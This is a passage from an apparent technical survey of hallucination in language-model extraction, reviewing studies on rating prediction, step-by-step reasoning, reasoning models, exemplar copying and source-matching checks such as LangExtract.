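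### Does hallucination make the predicted ratings worse?

Nie and Sun fed each model's records into three programs that predict ratings, then compared the programs' errors with the models' hallucination scores. They conclude that the link is non-monotonic. In their view, a moderate amount of hallucination can help prediction, because looser wording covers more of what customers mean, while very high and very low amounts harm it. They suggest that the models with the lowest hallucination rates were too cautious and returned too little.

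These results are for musical instruments with TGNN, the most accurate of the three programs in the main comparison. The error is the average squared difference between the predicted and actual number of stars.

| Model | ADR | OFR | Rating error |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1-8B | 0.1153 | 0.9121 | 1.0960 |
| LLaMA 3.2-3B | 0.0998 | 0.7256 | 1.1217 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.0865 | 0.9007 | 1.1526 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0775 | 0.9199 | 1.1341 |
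| LLaMA 3.3-70B | 0.0674 | 0.9852 | 1.1433 |
| Distilled Llama 8B | 0.0541 | 0.8480 | 1.1507 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.0322 | 0.9153 | 1.1286 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.0294 | 0.7273 | 1.1496 |
| Distilled Qwen 14B | 0.0124 | 0.9289 | 1.1600 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.0073 | 0.9667 | 1.1475 |

The model with the highest ADR has the lowest error, and the model with the worst OFR has the second-lowest. The table shows that less hallucination, as these scores define it, does not guarantee better predictions. It also gives no evidence that too much hallucination is harmful, because the models that hallucinate most by these scores have the lowest errors.

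The pattern is also weak. The rank correlation between ADR and error in this table is −0.55, on a scale from −1 for opposite orderings to 1 for identical ones. With ten models, a value of that size could be due to chance. The correlation is −0.04 for industrial products and −0.16 for Yelp, so ADR and error are almost unrelated on those datasets. OFR and error are also almost unrelated on musical instruments.

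A comparison across models can't establish the cause. The ten models differ in size, family and training, and presumably in how many opinions they find and how long their phrases are. Any of these differences could change the predictions. It is plausible that some models returned too little, but Nie and Sun do not report the number of records per review, which would be the simplest check. A stronger test would start from one model's records, replace a known share of them with invented ones, and train the same rating program on each version, so that only the amount of ungrounded content varied.

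The differences in error are also small. On Yelp, TGNN's error with the eight ordinary models ranges from 1.3370 to 1.3421, a gap of about 0.4%. On musical instruments, the extracted records did not always help. The original TGNN, which uses no records from a language model, had an error of 1.1289, and the error was higher with records from seven of the ten models in the table. Nie and Sun's main results use LLaMA 3.1-8B, which gave the lowest error of the ten on this dataset.

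Other research gives a reason to expect such small effects. Programs that predict ratings also use past ratings, which carry much of the information, so they can work well with bad text or none. Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Do Reviews Matter for Recommendations in the Era of Large Language Models?*, removed the reviews from Amazon datasets or shuffled them so that they no longer matched the customer and product. In both cases, the results hardly changed for RGCL, a program that Nie and Sun also used as a comparison, or for a language model that Tan and colleagues had fine-tuned to predict ratings.

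Shuffled reviews are almost entirely ungrounded, since every opinion is about somebody else's purchase. If a program's error stays the same when all of its text is wrong, that error can't show whether a few extracted opinions were invented. Some systems are more sensitive to shuffling. When LLaMA 3B predicted ratings directly from a prompt without examples, shuffling the video game reviews raised its average error from 0.84 to 1.02 stars. But removing the reviews altogether generally improved this kind of prediction, so shuffled reviews led to worse predictions than no reviews.

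Doubts about the value of review text predate these language models. Sachdeva and McAuley (2020), in *How Useful are Reviews for Recommendation?*, found several cases in which the leading review-based methods failed to beat existing baselines, especially outside a few narrow settings. *How Much Do Reviews Really Contribute?* (2026) found more benefit. Adding review text to a standard method lowered the rating error across datasets, though it did not reliably improve the ranking of products. Review text can therefore help, but its effect is usually too small and too dependent on the program to serve as a measure of faithful extraction.

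Rating error is also the wrong test for some uses of the records. Nie and Sun designed HADSF for recommendations that come with an explanation. A false statement in that explanation, such as that earlier buyers praised the laptop's price, would mislead a shopper even if the predicted rating were exactly right.

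## Does asking for step-by-step reasoning help in other extraction tasks?

Asking for step-by-step reasoning improved extraction slightly in some studies, though in several of these the model gave its reasons after the answer. In the largest study, it lowered the scores of most models. These studies mainly measured accuracy, meaning agreement with an answer key, and a few also counted format failures. None compared the share of ungrounded records with and without reasoning, which Nie and Sun tried to do for reviews.

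### Explanations that follow the answer

Step-by-step reasoning helped slightly in an early test with GPT-3, OpenAI's main model before ChatGPT. In *Revisiting Relation Extraction in the era of Large Language Models*, Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2023) gave the model news sentences and asked for relations, such as who worked for which organization or which town was in which country. The prompt contained 12 examples, and adding a short explanation to each raised F1 from 76.5 to 78.2. The test set had only 288 items, so the difference amounts to a handful of answers.

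The paper also credits the explanations with a large improvement in format: outputs that broke the requested format fell from 12.5% to 1.1%, and relation types from outside the permitted list fell from over 120 to one. This comparison probably mixes two models, because elsewhere the paper gives the 12.5% and the 120 as results for Flan-T5, a much smaller model from Google. For GPT-3 without explanations, it reports 18 inputs with an off-list relation. A drop from 18 to one would still be a clear reduction in out-of-schema output, like the one Nie and Sun found. Some of those off-list records were faithful to the text, such as "Shoot" where the list had only "Kill".

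In the published prompts, every explanation comes after the relations it explains. GPT-3 also wrote the relations first when it processed a new sentence, so its own explanation couldn't change them. Any benefit must have come from the explanations in the prompts' examples.

Some of those explanations justify records that the text doesn't support. In one exemplar, the sentence calls for Haiti's president, Jean-Bertrand Aristide, to be returned to power. The answer lists him as living in Haiti, and the explanation given is that he was president "and therefore lived in Haiti". Another exemplar, for a dataset of newspaper articles, has a sentence about Tony Blair and the false premise that Saddam Hussein had a secret arsenal. But the answer gives Hussein's places of birth and death, and the explanation asserts both without giving a reason. The answers in that dataset came from Freebase, an online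 database of facts, rather than from people reading the sentences.

Such records may be true, but they are ungrounded. They also make F1 misleading, because a model gets credit for supplying the same unsupported facts as the answer key. Wadhwa and colleagues then trained Flan-T5 on relations followed by explanations that GPT-3 had written. Compared with training on relations alone, F1 rose by 5.5 points on the news sentences, 9.0 on drug side effects and 4.2 on the newspaper dataset. Part of the gain on the newspaper dataset could come from better recall of facts that aren't in the sentences.

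The researchers also had annotators check answers that the scoring had counted as wrong. Of 183 such relations from the news sentences, the annotators agreed that 92 could reasonably be derived from the text. This check is close to a test of grounding, but the paper reports it only for the GPT-3 prompt without explanations.

### Clinical relations in English and Turkish

Aidynkyzy, Dikenelli and colleagues (2026), in *Relation Extraction Capabilities of LLMs on Clinical Text*, compared several kinds of reasoning prompt on 500 sentences from American hospital records, in English and in Turkish translation. Each prompt named two items in a sentence, such as a drug and a symptom, and the model had to choose one of eight relations between them, such as "treatment improves medical problem". The table gives average F1 for four models from 2024 and early 2025 (Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash,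 GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3), calculated from the paper's published scores.

| Exemplars | Written reasoning | English | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Steps before the answer | 76.0 | 64.1 |
| Random | None | 79.7 | 70.9 |
| Random | Steps before the answer | 82.8 | 80.1 |
| Similar to the input | None | 87.9 | 82.0 |
| Similar to the input | One sentence after the answer | 88.5 | 83.1 |
| Similar to the input | Longer explanation after the answer | 84.9 | 78.7 |
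| Similar to the input | Questions and replies after the answer | 83.2 | 75.4 |

In English, the choice of exemplars mattered more than the reasoning. DeepSeek-V3 achieved the best single result, 91.8 in English, with the one-sentence format, but it scored 90.6 without any explanation, a difference of about six sentences out of 500. The one-sentence explanation hardly counts as reasoning, since it only repeats the chosen relation: this treatment "IS ADMINISTERED FOR" that problem. Longer explanations in the exemplars mostly lowered the scores. With the question-and-reply format, DeepSeek-V3 fell from 85.2 to 65.4 in Turkish.

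The best evidence for reasoning in this study comes from the results with random exemplars. Here the model did reason before answering, and it scored higher than without reasoning in seven of eight comparisons. However, the reasoning prompt also explained how to choose a relation, and those instructions may explain some of the improvement. Without exemplars, only Gemini 1.5 Flash has a published score without reasoning, and reasoning made almost no difference (80.2 against 79.8 in English, 76.8 against 77.2 in Turkish).

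This task can't show whether reasoning leads a model to invent a drug or a symptom, because the prompt supplies both. But a model can still choose a relation that the sentence doesn't support. With similar exemplars and no reasoning, Gemini 1.5 Flash labeled the treatment as having helped in 11% of the Turkish sentences that said only that a patient received it. Such a label would be a serious ungrounded record in a medical database. Aidynkyzy and colleagues give this breakdown for only one prompt, so the effect of reasoning on these errors is unknown.

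Another medical study gives less support for asking models to reason before they answer. In *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction*, Spaanderman, Prathaban and colleagues (2025) tested six kinds of prompt with 15 models on pathology and radiology reports. Chain-of-thought prompting with examples was best in 10 of the 105 combinations of model and task. Few-shot prompting without reasoning was best in 28, and a prompt that split the task into a series of smaller questions was best in 37.

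The paper also reports a larger average gain over direct prompting for chain-of-thought (8.2%) than for few-shot (5.1%), but each average appears to cover only the combinations in which that prompt ranked first. If so, the 8.2% describes only the ten cases in which reasoning worked best, and it isn't comparable with the 5.1%.

### Ninety-five models on clinical text

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) report the largest test in *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*. They ran 95 models on 87 tasks based on patient records, case reports and online consultations in nine languages. The direct prompt asked for the answer in a set format and forbade any explanation. The other prompt asked the model to work step by step and give a detailed analysis before the result. Neither prompt included examples.

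Step-by-step reasoning lowered the average scores of 82 of the 95 models. GPT-4o, for example, fell from 44.2 to 40.7 out of 100. The other 13 models gained 0.1 to 2.2 points, and seven of them are from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. To check whether the prompts' wording caused the drop, the researchers wrote four more pairs of prompts and ran them on four large open-weight models. Scores fell with all five pairs, including the original, by 2.9% to 8.1%.

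Wu and colleagues conclude that asking for step-by-step reasoning harms weaker models' performance more. They ranked the models by score with the direct prompt and divided them into fifths. The last column below is calculated from their scores for individual models.

| Models | Loss as a share of the score | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest fifth | 5.8% | 2.4 |
| Second | 6.7% | 2.6 |
| Third | 7.2% | 2.4 |
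| Fourth | 8.6% | 2.4 |
| Weakest fifth | 9.9% | 1.9 |

As a percentage of each model's score, the loss shrinks very regularly as models get stronger, but this is because a loss of two points is a larger share of a score of 20 than of a score of 40. The trend disappears when the loss is measured in points, and the weakest models lost the fewest. The data therefore give little reason to think that a stronger model from the same period would have avoided the problem.

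The average score also combines different metrics: accuracy for classification, F1 for entity and event extraction, and word overlap with a reference text for question answering and summarization. Neither the paper nor its appendix gives separate results for entity or event extraction. Reasoning could have helped with one of these and hurt with the other, and the average would not show it.

Format failures may account for part of the loss, because an answer that a program can't read scores nothing even if every fact in it is right. For one analysis, the researchers kept only models that gave a valid response in more than 90% of cases when reasoning, which implies that some models did not. The paper doesn't separate format failures from wrong answers.

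A companion paper suggests a better use of the extra text in a prompt. Wu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *BRIDGE*, used the same tasks to compare reasoning with five randomly chosen exemplars. Exemplars raised the scores of 91 of the 95 models, often by a wide margin:

| Model | Direct | Reasoning | Five exemplars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.8 | 43.3 | 53.4 |
| GPT-4o | 44.2 | 40.7 | 52.6 |
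| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 43.8 | 40.5 | 55.5 |

Neither paper tested exemplars and reasoning together, the combination that worked best for the larger model in Nie and Sun's test. Both papers' scores again measure accuracy, which exemplars can raise without making the records more faithful.

### Long reasoning and reasoning that leaves the text

Wu and colleagues found that, for GPT-4o and three models with 70 to 72 billion parameters, the performance loss from step-by-step reasoning grew with the length of the reasoning. They sorted each task's inputs by the number of words in the model's reasoning, divided them into ten equal groups, and compared prompts with and without step-by-step reasoning on the same inputs within each group. For GPT-4o, the loss rose from about 5% in the groups with the shortest reasoning to about 15% in those with the longest.

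Difficulty alone doesn't explain this result. Hard inputs tend to produce long reasoning, but scores with the direct prompt fell much less on the same inputs. The result still doesn't prove that longer reasoning causes errors. Misreading a patient's record may instead lengthen the reasoning, because the model generates more text to reconcile the misreading with the rest of the record. To tell which causes which, researchers would have to limit the length of the reasoning and check whether the drop in scores shrinks.

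The second analysis is closer to the question of grounding. A program extracted the medical concepts from each input and from the model's reasoning, treating different names for the same thing as one concept. If N is the set of concepts in the input and R is the set in the reasoning, the two measures are:

```
overlap  = (concepts in both R and N) / (concepts in R or N)
coverage = (concepts in both R and N) / (concepts in N)
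```

Suppose a patient's record includes fever, cough, asthma and aspirin, and the reasoning includes fever, cough, asthma, pneumonia and sepsis. The two share three of six distinct concepts, so overlap is 3/6, or 0.5. The reasoning includes three of the record's four concepts, so coverage is 3/4, or 0.75.

The loss from reasoning was smaller when overlap or coverage was high, which fits the idea that reasoning does less harm when it stays close to the source. But scores with the direct prompt also rose with both measures, so some of the inputs with high overlap were probably just easier. Overlap falls both when the reasoning leaves out a concept, like aspirin in the example, and when it adds concepts, like pneumonia and sepsis. The most useful measure of grounding would be the share of concepts in the reasoning that are absent from the input, which is two out of five in the example, but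 Wu and colleagues don't report it.

They also compared the words in reasoning that led to right and wrong answers, after removing any word that was in the input, which left only terms the model had introduced. Numbers, units of measurement and abbreviations such as "plt" for platelet count were more common before wrong answers. Some of the numbers may have come from legitimate calculations, but a number that appears in the reasoning and not in the source is worth checking.

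### What an audit of the reasoning found

The researchers used another OpenAI model, o3, to check the reasoning for three faults: unsupported or false claims, omissions, and incomplete reasoning. Unsupported or false claims are the closest match to ungrounded content. The last column shows how much each model's average score fell in the main test.

| Model | Reasoning with an unsupported or false claim | Loss of score on all 87 tasks |
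|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7.7% | 8.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 23.1% | 6.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 25.4% | 7.6% |
| Me-LLaMA-70B | 27.5% | 9.3% |

These are not rates of ungrounded extraction, because the audit covered two tasks on diagnosing a disease and one on predicting whether a patient would die. Diagnosis requires going beyond what is written in the record, which an extraction system should not do. The audit also had o3 count false medical statements, such as an impossible dose range, along with claims that the input didn't support. One faulty claim was enough to flag a whole piece of reasoning, even if the final answer was correct.

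The researchers also had no baseline from direct prompting, because the direct prompt produced no reasoning to audit and they did not check its final answers for unsupported claims. The 25.4% for Llama-3.3-70B therefore can't show that reasoning made the model's answers less faithful.

A medical expert reviewed 200 of the judgments, and about 97% of the claims that o3 had flagged as hallucinations were faulty. This suggests that few of o3's flags were false alarms, but the figure doesn't measure how many faults o3 missed, so the true rates may be higher.

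GPT-4o had about a third as many flagged cases as Llama-3.3-70B, yet reasoning lowered GPT-4o's average score slightly more. This suggests that invented claims were not the only reason for the lower scores, though the comparison is rough because the audit covered only three of the 87 tasks.

The expert also noticed cases in which a model treated a condition from the patient's past as a current one. A search for the condition's name would find it in the record, and the overlap between concepts would be perfect. The claim would still be ungrounded, because the record lists the condition only as a past one.

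### When the output can only use words from the text

Nagar, Schlegel and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs are not Zero-Shot Reasoners for Biomedical Information Extraction*, restricted the output so that a model could return only stretches of the input text and labels from the permitted list. Hallucinations in their early trials had made the output hard to process. The restriction ruled out one kind of ungrounded content, invented words, but a model could still choose the wrong words.

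One study tested three models, now very old, on 12 datasets for recognizing entities such as genes and body parts. The prompts contained no examples. In the chain-of-thought version, the model first marked all entities of a general type and then gave each one a more specific label. This fixed sequence of two tasks is a narrower form of reasoning than the free analysis in the 95-model study.

| Model | F1 for finding entities: direct | F1 for finding entities: chain-of-thought |
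|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B | 3.3 | 1.5 |
| Llama-2-7B | 6.5 | 4.9 |
| Llama-2-70B | 8.6 | 10.3 |

According to the paper's summary, standard prompting was consistently better, but the largest model found entities more accurately with chain-of-thought. The summary is right about the study's 14 classification datasets, where chain-of-thought lowered the three models' scores by between 4.3 and 5.2 points. All the entity scores are extremely low compared with the scores of about 90 that specialized systems reach on comparable tests, so a difference between 8.6 and 10.3 is weak evidence about models that can do the task.

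Because the restriction made invented words impossible, these results can't show whether reasoning increases or reduces them, but they do show that such a restriction doesn't guarantee accuracy. *CodeNER* (2025) reports slightly more promising results for reasoning without exemplars. Adding "Let's think step by step" showed potential to improve entity recognition when the prompt looked like program code.

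### How reasoning can remove or add ungrounded records

Written reasoning becomes part of the text from which the model produces its records. In the notation used earlier for exemplars, I is the instruction, E the exemplars and x the review. If the model first writes the reasoning r and then the records y, the probability is:

```
p(r, y | I, E, x) = p(r | I, E, x) × p(y | I, E, x, r)
```

In the second factor, r has the same position as the exemplars and the review, so its words can end up in the records just as an exemplar's can. Here are two invented pieces of reasoning about the price in the laptop review:

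```
A: Words about price: "price a bit high". This is a complaint.

B: The laptop is fast and light, and the price is only a bit high,
   so the customer probably thinks it is good value.
```

After A, the phrase "price a bit high" is in the text twice, once in the review and once right before the records, so the model is more likely to copy it. This kind of reasoning can also prevent an invented record. If the model looks for words about durability and writes "none", it is less likely to invent an opinion about durability.

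After B, the phrase right before the records is "good value". If the model copies that phrase as the opinion, the record is ungrounded, even though each reasoning step sounded reasonable. *Supervised Fine Tuning of Large Language Models* (2025) cites this kind of "over-reasoning" as the cause of relations that did not exist in the source documents. The exemplar about Aristide also records an inference as if the sentence had stated it.

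If the model writes the records before its explanation, as in the prompts of Wadhwa and colleagues, neither A nor B can affect the records. The explanation may still help a person check them, but it can also be a plausible justification for a mistake.

Step-by-step reasoning may also help with some parts of a record and harm others, as it seems to have done in Nie and Sun's test. An aspect label often requires some interpretation, whereas an opinion phrase should be copied exactly. A prompt could therefore try to get the benefit without the harm by asking the model to extract exact quotations first and to interpret only when choosing labels. None of these studies compared such a prompt with free reasoning.

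## Do models trained to reason extract more faithfully?

Little evidence suggests that models trained to reason extract more faithfully. In the most direct test, switching on a model's built-in reasoning lowered its extraction score by two points before the model was trained on the task and by about four points afterwards. Another model, trained to reason specifically about names, did better than general reasoning models, but most of the improvement came from better training data. Neither study counted ungrounded records.

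In the 95-model clinical study, the models had to be prompted to reason. Reasoning models do so without being prompted. Some of them, including Alibaba's Qwen3 family, reason at length before answering when *thinking mode* is on and answer directly when it is off. Researchers can therefore test the same model with and without reasoning, which is a cleaner comparison than the one between ordinary and R1-distilled models in Nie and Sun's tables.

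One reason to doubt that these models extract more faithfully is that their training in reasoning may not include extraction. *DeepSeek-R1* lists about 80,000 training prompts in mathematics, coding, science and logic, plus 66,000 general ones judged for helpfulness and harmlessness, but no extraction category. Background knowledge helps a model answer a science question correctly and earn its reward, but the model has to keep that knowledge out of the record when it extracts information.

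### Biographies with thinking on and off

The earlier remark about "over-reasoning" comes from *Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models for Domain-Specific Knowledge Graph Construction* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2025). They used Qwen3-8B to extract 14 kinds of information, including dates of birth, offices held, relatives and colleagues, from texts about historical figures from China's Hunan province. They fine-tuned the model on 100 annotated samples and tested it on 30 others. An epoch is one pass through the training samples. Scores run from 0 to 100.

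| Epochs of fine-tuning | Thinking off | Thinking on | Loss from thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.6 | 71.7 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 87.6 | 84.3 | 3.3 |
| 30 | 89.0 | 84.8 | 4.2 |
| 50 | 89.4 | 85.1 | 4.3 |

Thinking lowered the score at every stage, but the gap may have grown because of the training. The sample answers contained only the finished records, so fine-tuning taught the model to answer immediately and gave it no practice at thinking first. The first row is the fairer comparison, and its two-point difference on 30 samples is small.

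The score also depends heavily on the weights given to the 14 fields. Hao and colleagues tried ten sets of weights and chose a randomly generated one because it best separated the stages of fine-tuning. With thinking off and no fine-tuning, the same model scored from 73.6 to 80.4 depending on the weights. That range is wider than any gap in the table, and Hao and colleagues compared thinking modes using only the chosen set.

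The score also doesn't detect invented relatives and colleagues well. Names and dates had to match the answer key exactly, but the program compared embeddings for relatives and colleagues, and each of those two fields made up only about 7% of the total. If a model listed four real colleagues and one invented one, its score would probably drop very little.

The evidence on grounding is therefore the researchers' observation that the model added relations, which they attribute to its "implicit knowledge". They don't report how many it added. Their explanation is plausible because the test included people as famous as Mao Zedong, who appear often in language models' training data. If a text says only that the general Zeng Guofan organized an army in 1853, the model might generate the fact that Zuo Zongtang was his aide while reasoning, then include that relation in its answer. The relation would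 be true but ungrounded, like the author's name that GPT-5.4 supplied for a paper title.

Hao and colleagues also saw repetitive and looping output with thinking on. That could lower the score even if the model invented nothing, so we can't use the loss in the table to estimate how much invented content thinking caused.

### Training a model to reason about names

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Reasoning Paradigm for Named Entity Recognition*, trained a model to reason about the extraction task itself. Their model, ReasoningNER, finds the names of people, organizations and other entities in a sentence. They built it in five steps:

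1. DeepSeek-R1 extracted the entities from an existing collection of sentences and wrote out its reasoning.
2. The researchers kept a sample only if the reasoning justified every entity and every label was on the permitted list.
3. A second model scored the reasoning from 0 to 10, and they kept samples that scored at least 9. This left 45,787.
4. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to write the reasoning and then the entities.
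5. The model wrote 16 answers to each of several thousand further prompts, and reinforcement learning favored the answers with the highest reward.

```
reward = 10 × F1 + schema
schema = 1 if the format and all labels are valid, otherwise 0
```

ReasoningNER reached an average F1 of 72.4 on seven test sets, against 65.4 for the regular Qwen3-8B. But Huang and colleagues class both as reasoning models, so the seven points show the value of training for this task and not the value of reasoning. A breakdown for a smaller version, with 1.7 billion parameters, is more informative:

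| Training | F1 | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None for this task | 31.9 | |
| Original annotations | 40.3 | 8.4 |
| New annotations instead, without the reasoning | 60.6 | 20.3 |
| New annotations with the reasoning | 63.0 | 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning added | 65.1 | 2.1 |

Learning to write the reasoning added 2.4 points, while the better annotations added 20.3. A reasoning model produced those annotations, and the researchers filtered them by the quality of its reasoning, so reasoning may have been most useful in preparing the training data. A company that extracts records from millions of reviews could likewise use a reasoning model to label and filter training samples, then run a model that answers directly, which would be much cheaper than having the model reason about every review.

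Huang and colleagues did not measure grounding, and no part of the reward depends on whether a name appears in the sentence.

One sample shows that the model's reasoning can both introduce an ungrounded name and reject it. Given the sentence "Attorney General John Ashcroft, for example, is a career politician," the model looks for organizations and brings up the Department of Justice from its training, then rejects it because the sentence doesn't mention it. The final answer contains only John Ashcroft. Without that check, the model would have produced its answer from reasoning that included an ungrounded name and didn't reject it. The reasoning takes more than 300 words for a ten-word sentence, and Huang and colleagues list this length as a limitation.

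### Prompted reasoning on symptom histories

A final check also seemed to help in *Extracting OPQRST in Electronic Health Records using Large Language Models with Reasoning* (Luo, Gupta and colleagues, 2025). OPQRST is a mnemonic for questions about a symptom, beginning with its onset and what provokes or relieves it. The study used Llama-2-13B-chat, an old model without built-in reasoning, so it tests a procedure that the researchers wrote into the prompt. The model had to find the patient's main complaint, then the phrase that says when it began, and then review its reasoning before answering.

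The prompt had three examples. One note contained a complaint and its onset, one had a complaint but no onset, and one had neither. The examples therefore showed when to leave the answer empty.

For onset, the full prompt had an F1 of 0.94. Two versions with parts removed scored 0.84 and 0.77, though the paper's table and text are inconsistent about which part was removed from which version. An ordinary chain-of-thought prompt scored 0.49, but its single example gave the answer before the explanation, so it was a weak baseline. The test set had 85 samples, and a language model scored the answers and could accept a similar phrase instead of an exact match.

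Luo and colleagues say that the final check reduces hallucinations "to a large extent" but report no rate. They could have calculated one, because only 63 of the 85 samples had an onset, and any onset the model returned for the other 22 or so would have been wrong.

### Information that is stated, implied or missing

These results may be mixed because thinking helps a model read what a text states but misleads it about what the text only implies. The tests in *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) are relevant to this explanation, although none involved extraction. They used artificial worlds in which a program has a record of every fact, so it can mark answers automatically.

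In one test, the model received a description of rooms containing balls, keys and doors. Some questions were about facts directly visible in the description, such as the number of blue balls. Others were about causes and consequences, such as which floor tiles a rising flood would cover a few steps later. With thinking on, Claude Sonnet 4.6's error rate fell from 2.8% to 1.1% on the visible facts but rose from 19.7% to 24.0% on the causal questions. Claude Opus 4.6, a larger model also from Anthropic, showed the same pattern.

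Liu and colleagues suggest that careful reading is enough to answer the first kind of question, while the second requires the model to infer a series of intermediate states. Longer reasoning gives it more chances to get one wrong.

In a review, "battery life too short" states a complaint, while "I had to charge it twice before lunch" only implies one. If Liu and colleagues are right, thinking should make a model less likely to misread the first. With the second, a model that thinks might go beyond the reasonable inference and record that the battery is defective, which the customer never said. However, inferring poor battery life from frequent charging takes one short step, whereas the flood question takes several, so the rise in causal errors may not carry over to reviews.

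The pattern did not even hold throughout HalluWorld. The other two tests used chess positions and long logs of computer commands. These are Sonnet 4.6's error rates:

| Test | Visible facts: off | Visible facts: thinking | Causal questions: off | Causal questions: thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rooms | 2.8% | 1.1% | 19.7% | 24.0% |
| Chess | 33.3% | 10.7% | 49.0% | 44.0% |
| Command logs | 25.7% | 18.1% | 10.4% | 9.4% |

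Reasoning helped with visible facts in all three tests, but it made causal answers worse only in the rooms test. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had almost the same causal error rate in that test with reasoning (25.3%) as without it (24.5%). The first half of the explanation therefore has reasonable support, at least for this model, but the second half seems to hold only for one test and one family of models.

Thinking is not a dependable way to stop a model from filling in blanks. Some of the questions about the command logs could not be answered from the log, and the right response was that the model couldn't tell, much as when a document has no information for a field on a form. Sonnet 4.6 wrongly gave a definite answer to 41.3% of these questions without thinking and 36.5% with it. GPT-5.5 did so for 19.2% without reasoning, 23.1% at the medium setting and 15.7% at the high setting. There were only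 about a hundred such questions, so a change of four points amounts to about four answers.

### Recalled facts are a separate matter

Much of the research on whether reasoning causes hallucination tests a model's memory by asking questions without providing a source text. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) compares Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, with and without thinking on trivia questions. Thinking changed 12.3% of all answers from wrong to right and 5.4% from right to wrong, so the share of correct answers rose from 24.7% to 31.6%.

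Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, asked models about things that don't exist, such as "entermolecule chemistry". The reasoning models generally invented more than the others, although the worst model on the meaning of made-up terms was Gemma 3 12B, which the study doesn't class as a reasoning model. More reasoning did not make the problem worse. GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, explained 54.8% of the made-up terms at its low reasoning setting and 41.0% at medium. These figures exclude cases in which the model ran out of space before it answered, which happened often at the higher settings.

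Neither result says much about extraction, where better recall could even make a model more likely to supply a missing author or colleague.

*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) is more relevant to extraction. When the text in the prompt contradicted what DeepSeek-R1 had learned in training, the model gave priority to the text, as extraction requires. With very long inputs or reasoning, however, it could produce nonsense. The finding also covers only contradictions, so it doesn't show whether the model would fill in a company's founding date from its training when the document leaves the date out.

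### Should a reasoning model get exemplars?

Developers have tended to advise against using few-shot or chain-of-thought prompts with reasoning models. *From Harm to Help* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) cites DeepSeek's warning that few-shot prompts can hurt its R1 model's performance, which is why the company evaluated R1 without exemplars. It also cites OpenAI's guidance to avoid chain-of-thought prompts with its reasoning models. *Challenges in Ensuring AI Safety in DeepSeek-R1 Models* (2025) likewise recommends direct or structured prompts for R1 on complex tasks.

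Wang and colleagues tested whether better exemplars would solve the problem. For each question, they gave five smaller reasoning models the most relevant detailed solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 as exemplars. Accuracy fell for every model on both a mathematics contest and a set of difficult science questions. On the contest, one exemplar lowered accuracy by roughly 6% to 16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%.

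Part of the cause was copying. In one case, the exemplar and the new question both involved the digits 1 to 8. The exemplar's solution split the digits into two groups that each added to about 18. The model copied that step, although the new question was about divisibility by 22 and needed a different method. This resembles the copying effect in classification, except that the model copied a reasoning step instead of a label.

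A partial remedy was to remove the exemplars before the model wrote its answer. In the notation used earlier for written reasoning, E drops out of the last factor:

```
usual:     p(r | I, E, x) × p(y | I, E, x, r)
two-step:  p(r | I, E, x) × p(y | I, x, r)
```

In extraction, this would prevent the model from copying an opinion straight from an exemplar into the records. It wouldn't help if the model had already copied the opinion into its reasoning. That may be one reason why the two-step method did better than ordinary one-exemplar prompting in Wang and colleagues' tests, but worse than prompting with no exemplars.

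A longer procedure did beat direct prompting. The model compared the two questions, wrote down the general method behind the exemplar, and solved the new question without seeing the exemplar's solution. For extraction, the nearest equivalent would be to turn exemplars into written rules, such as "copy the reviewer's words" and "return an empty list if there are no opinions". Such rules contain no opinions about headphones that the model could copy into a laptop's records. This is reasonable to try, but Wang and colleagues did not test extraction.

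*Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* (2025) reports results more favorable to exemplars. On an earlier year's version of the same contest, one exemplar was best or nearly best for most sizes of the R1 models, while adding more rarely helped and often hurt. The two papers' results differ on the first exemplar, perhaps because Wang and colleagues used long solutions chosen for their similarity to the question. Both papers' results weigh against adding more exemplars, at least in mathematics.

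Exemplars may be worth including when extracting from customer reviews, even for a reasoning model. In *Explainable Sentiment Analysis with DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the full R1 model sorted Amazon reviews into five levels of sentiment with 76.8% accuracy without exemplars and 91.3% with 30. Exemplars can show where annotators drew the line between, say, the fourth and fifth levels, which is a convention the model can't work out by reasoning. An extraction schema has similar conventions, such as whether calling a price "a bit high" counts as negative. But a sentiment classifier can't copy an invented opinion phrase from an exemplar, so the gain in accuracy doesn't measure that risk.

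The exemplars would need careful checking. *Thinking in a Crowd* (2025) added helpful, irrelevant or misleading information to prompts and compared results with thinking mode on and off. Without added information, thinking raised accuracy by 9.9 points for a Qwen model and 13.0 for Tencent's Hunyuan. With misleading information, Qwen's gain shrank to two or three points, and with two misleading pieces, thinking made Hunyuan less accurate. An exemplar with an unsupported record is a different kind of misleading text, but it would be risky to rely on the model's reasoning to correct the mistake.

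## How can one check that an extracted item is in the source?

The simplest check is to search the review for the words of each extracted opinion. This catches "Good quality for price" in the laptop output, takes almost no computation, and works the same way with any prompt. But it can't show whether a record has the right aspect and sentiment. That requires a check of meaning, and such checks make more mistakes.

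### Searching for the words

LangExtract, a free program that Google released in July 2025, uses a language model to extract items and then looks up each one in the source. A developer gives it an instruction and one or more examples. The program stores the exact character positions of each item so that a reader can see it highlighted in its original context (Goel and Kiraly, *Introducing LangExtract*, 2025).

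The *LangExtract* README on PyPI warns that models "may occasionally extract content from few-shot examples rather than the input text". The program gives no position to an item it can't find in the input text, and one line of code removes all such items. By default, it also shows a warning when an example's output doesn't follow the wording and order of its sample text, so a developer can fix the example before running the extraction.

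The clearest account of the matching is HexDocs' *Alignment and Spans*, a guide to an independent version of LangExtract in another programming language. That version follows the matching rules of Google's version 1.6.0:

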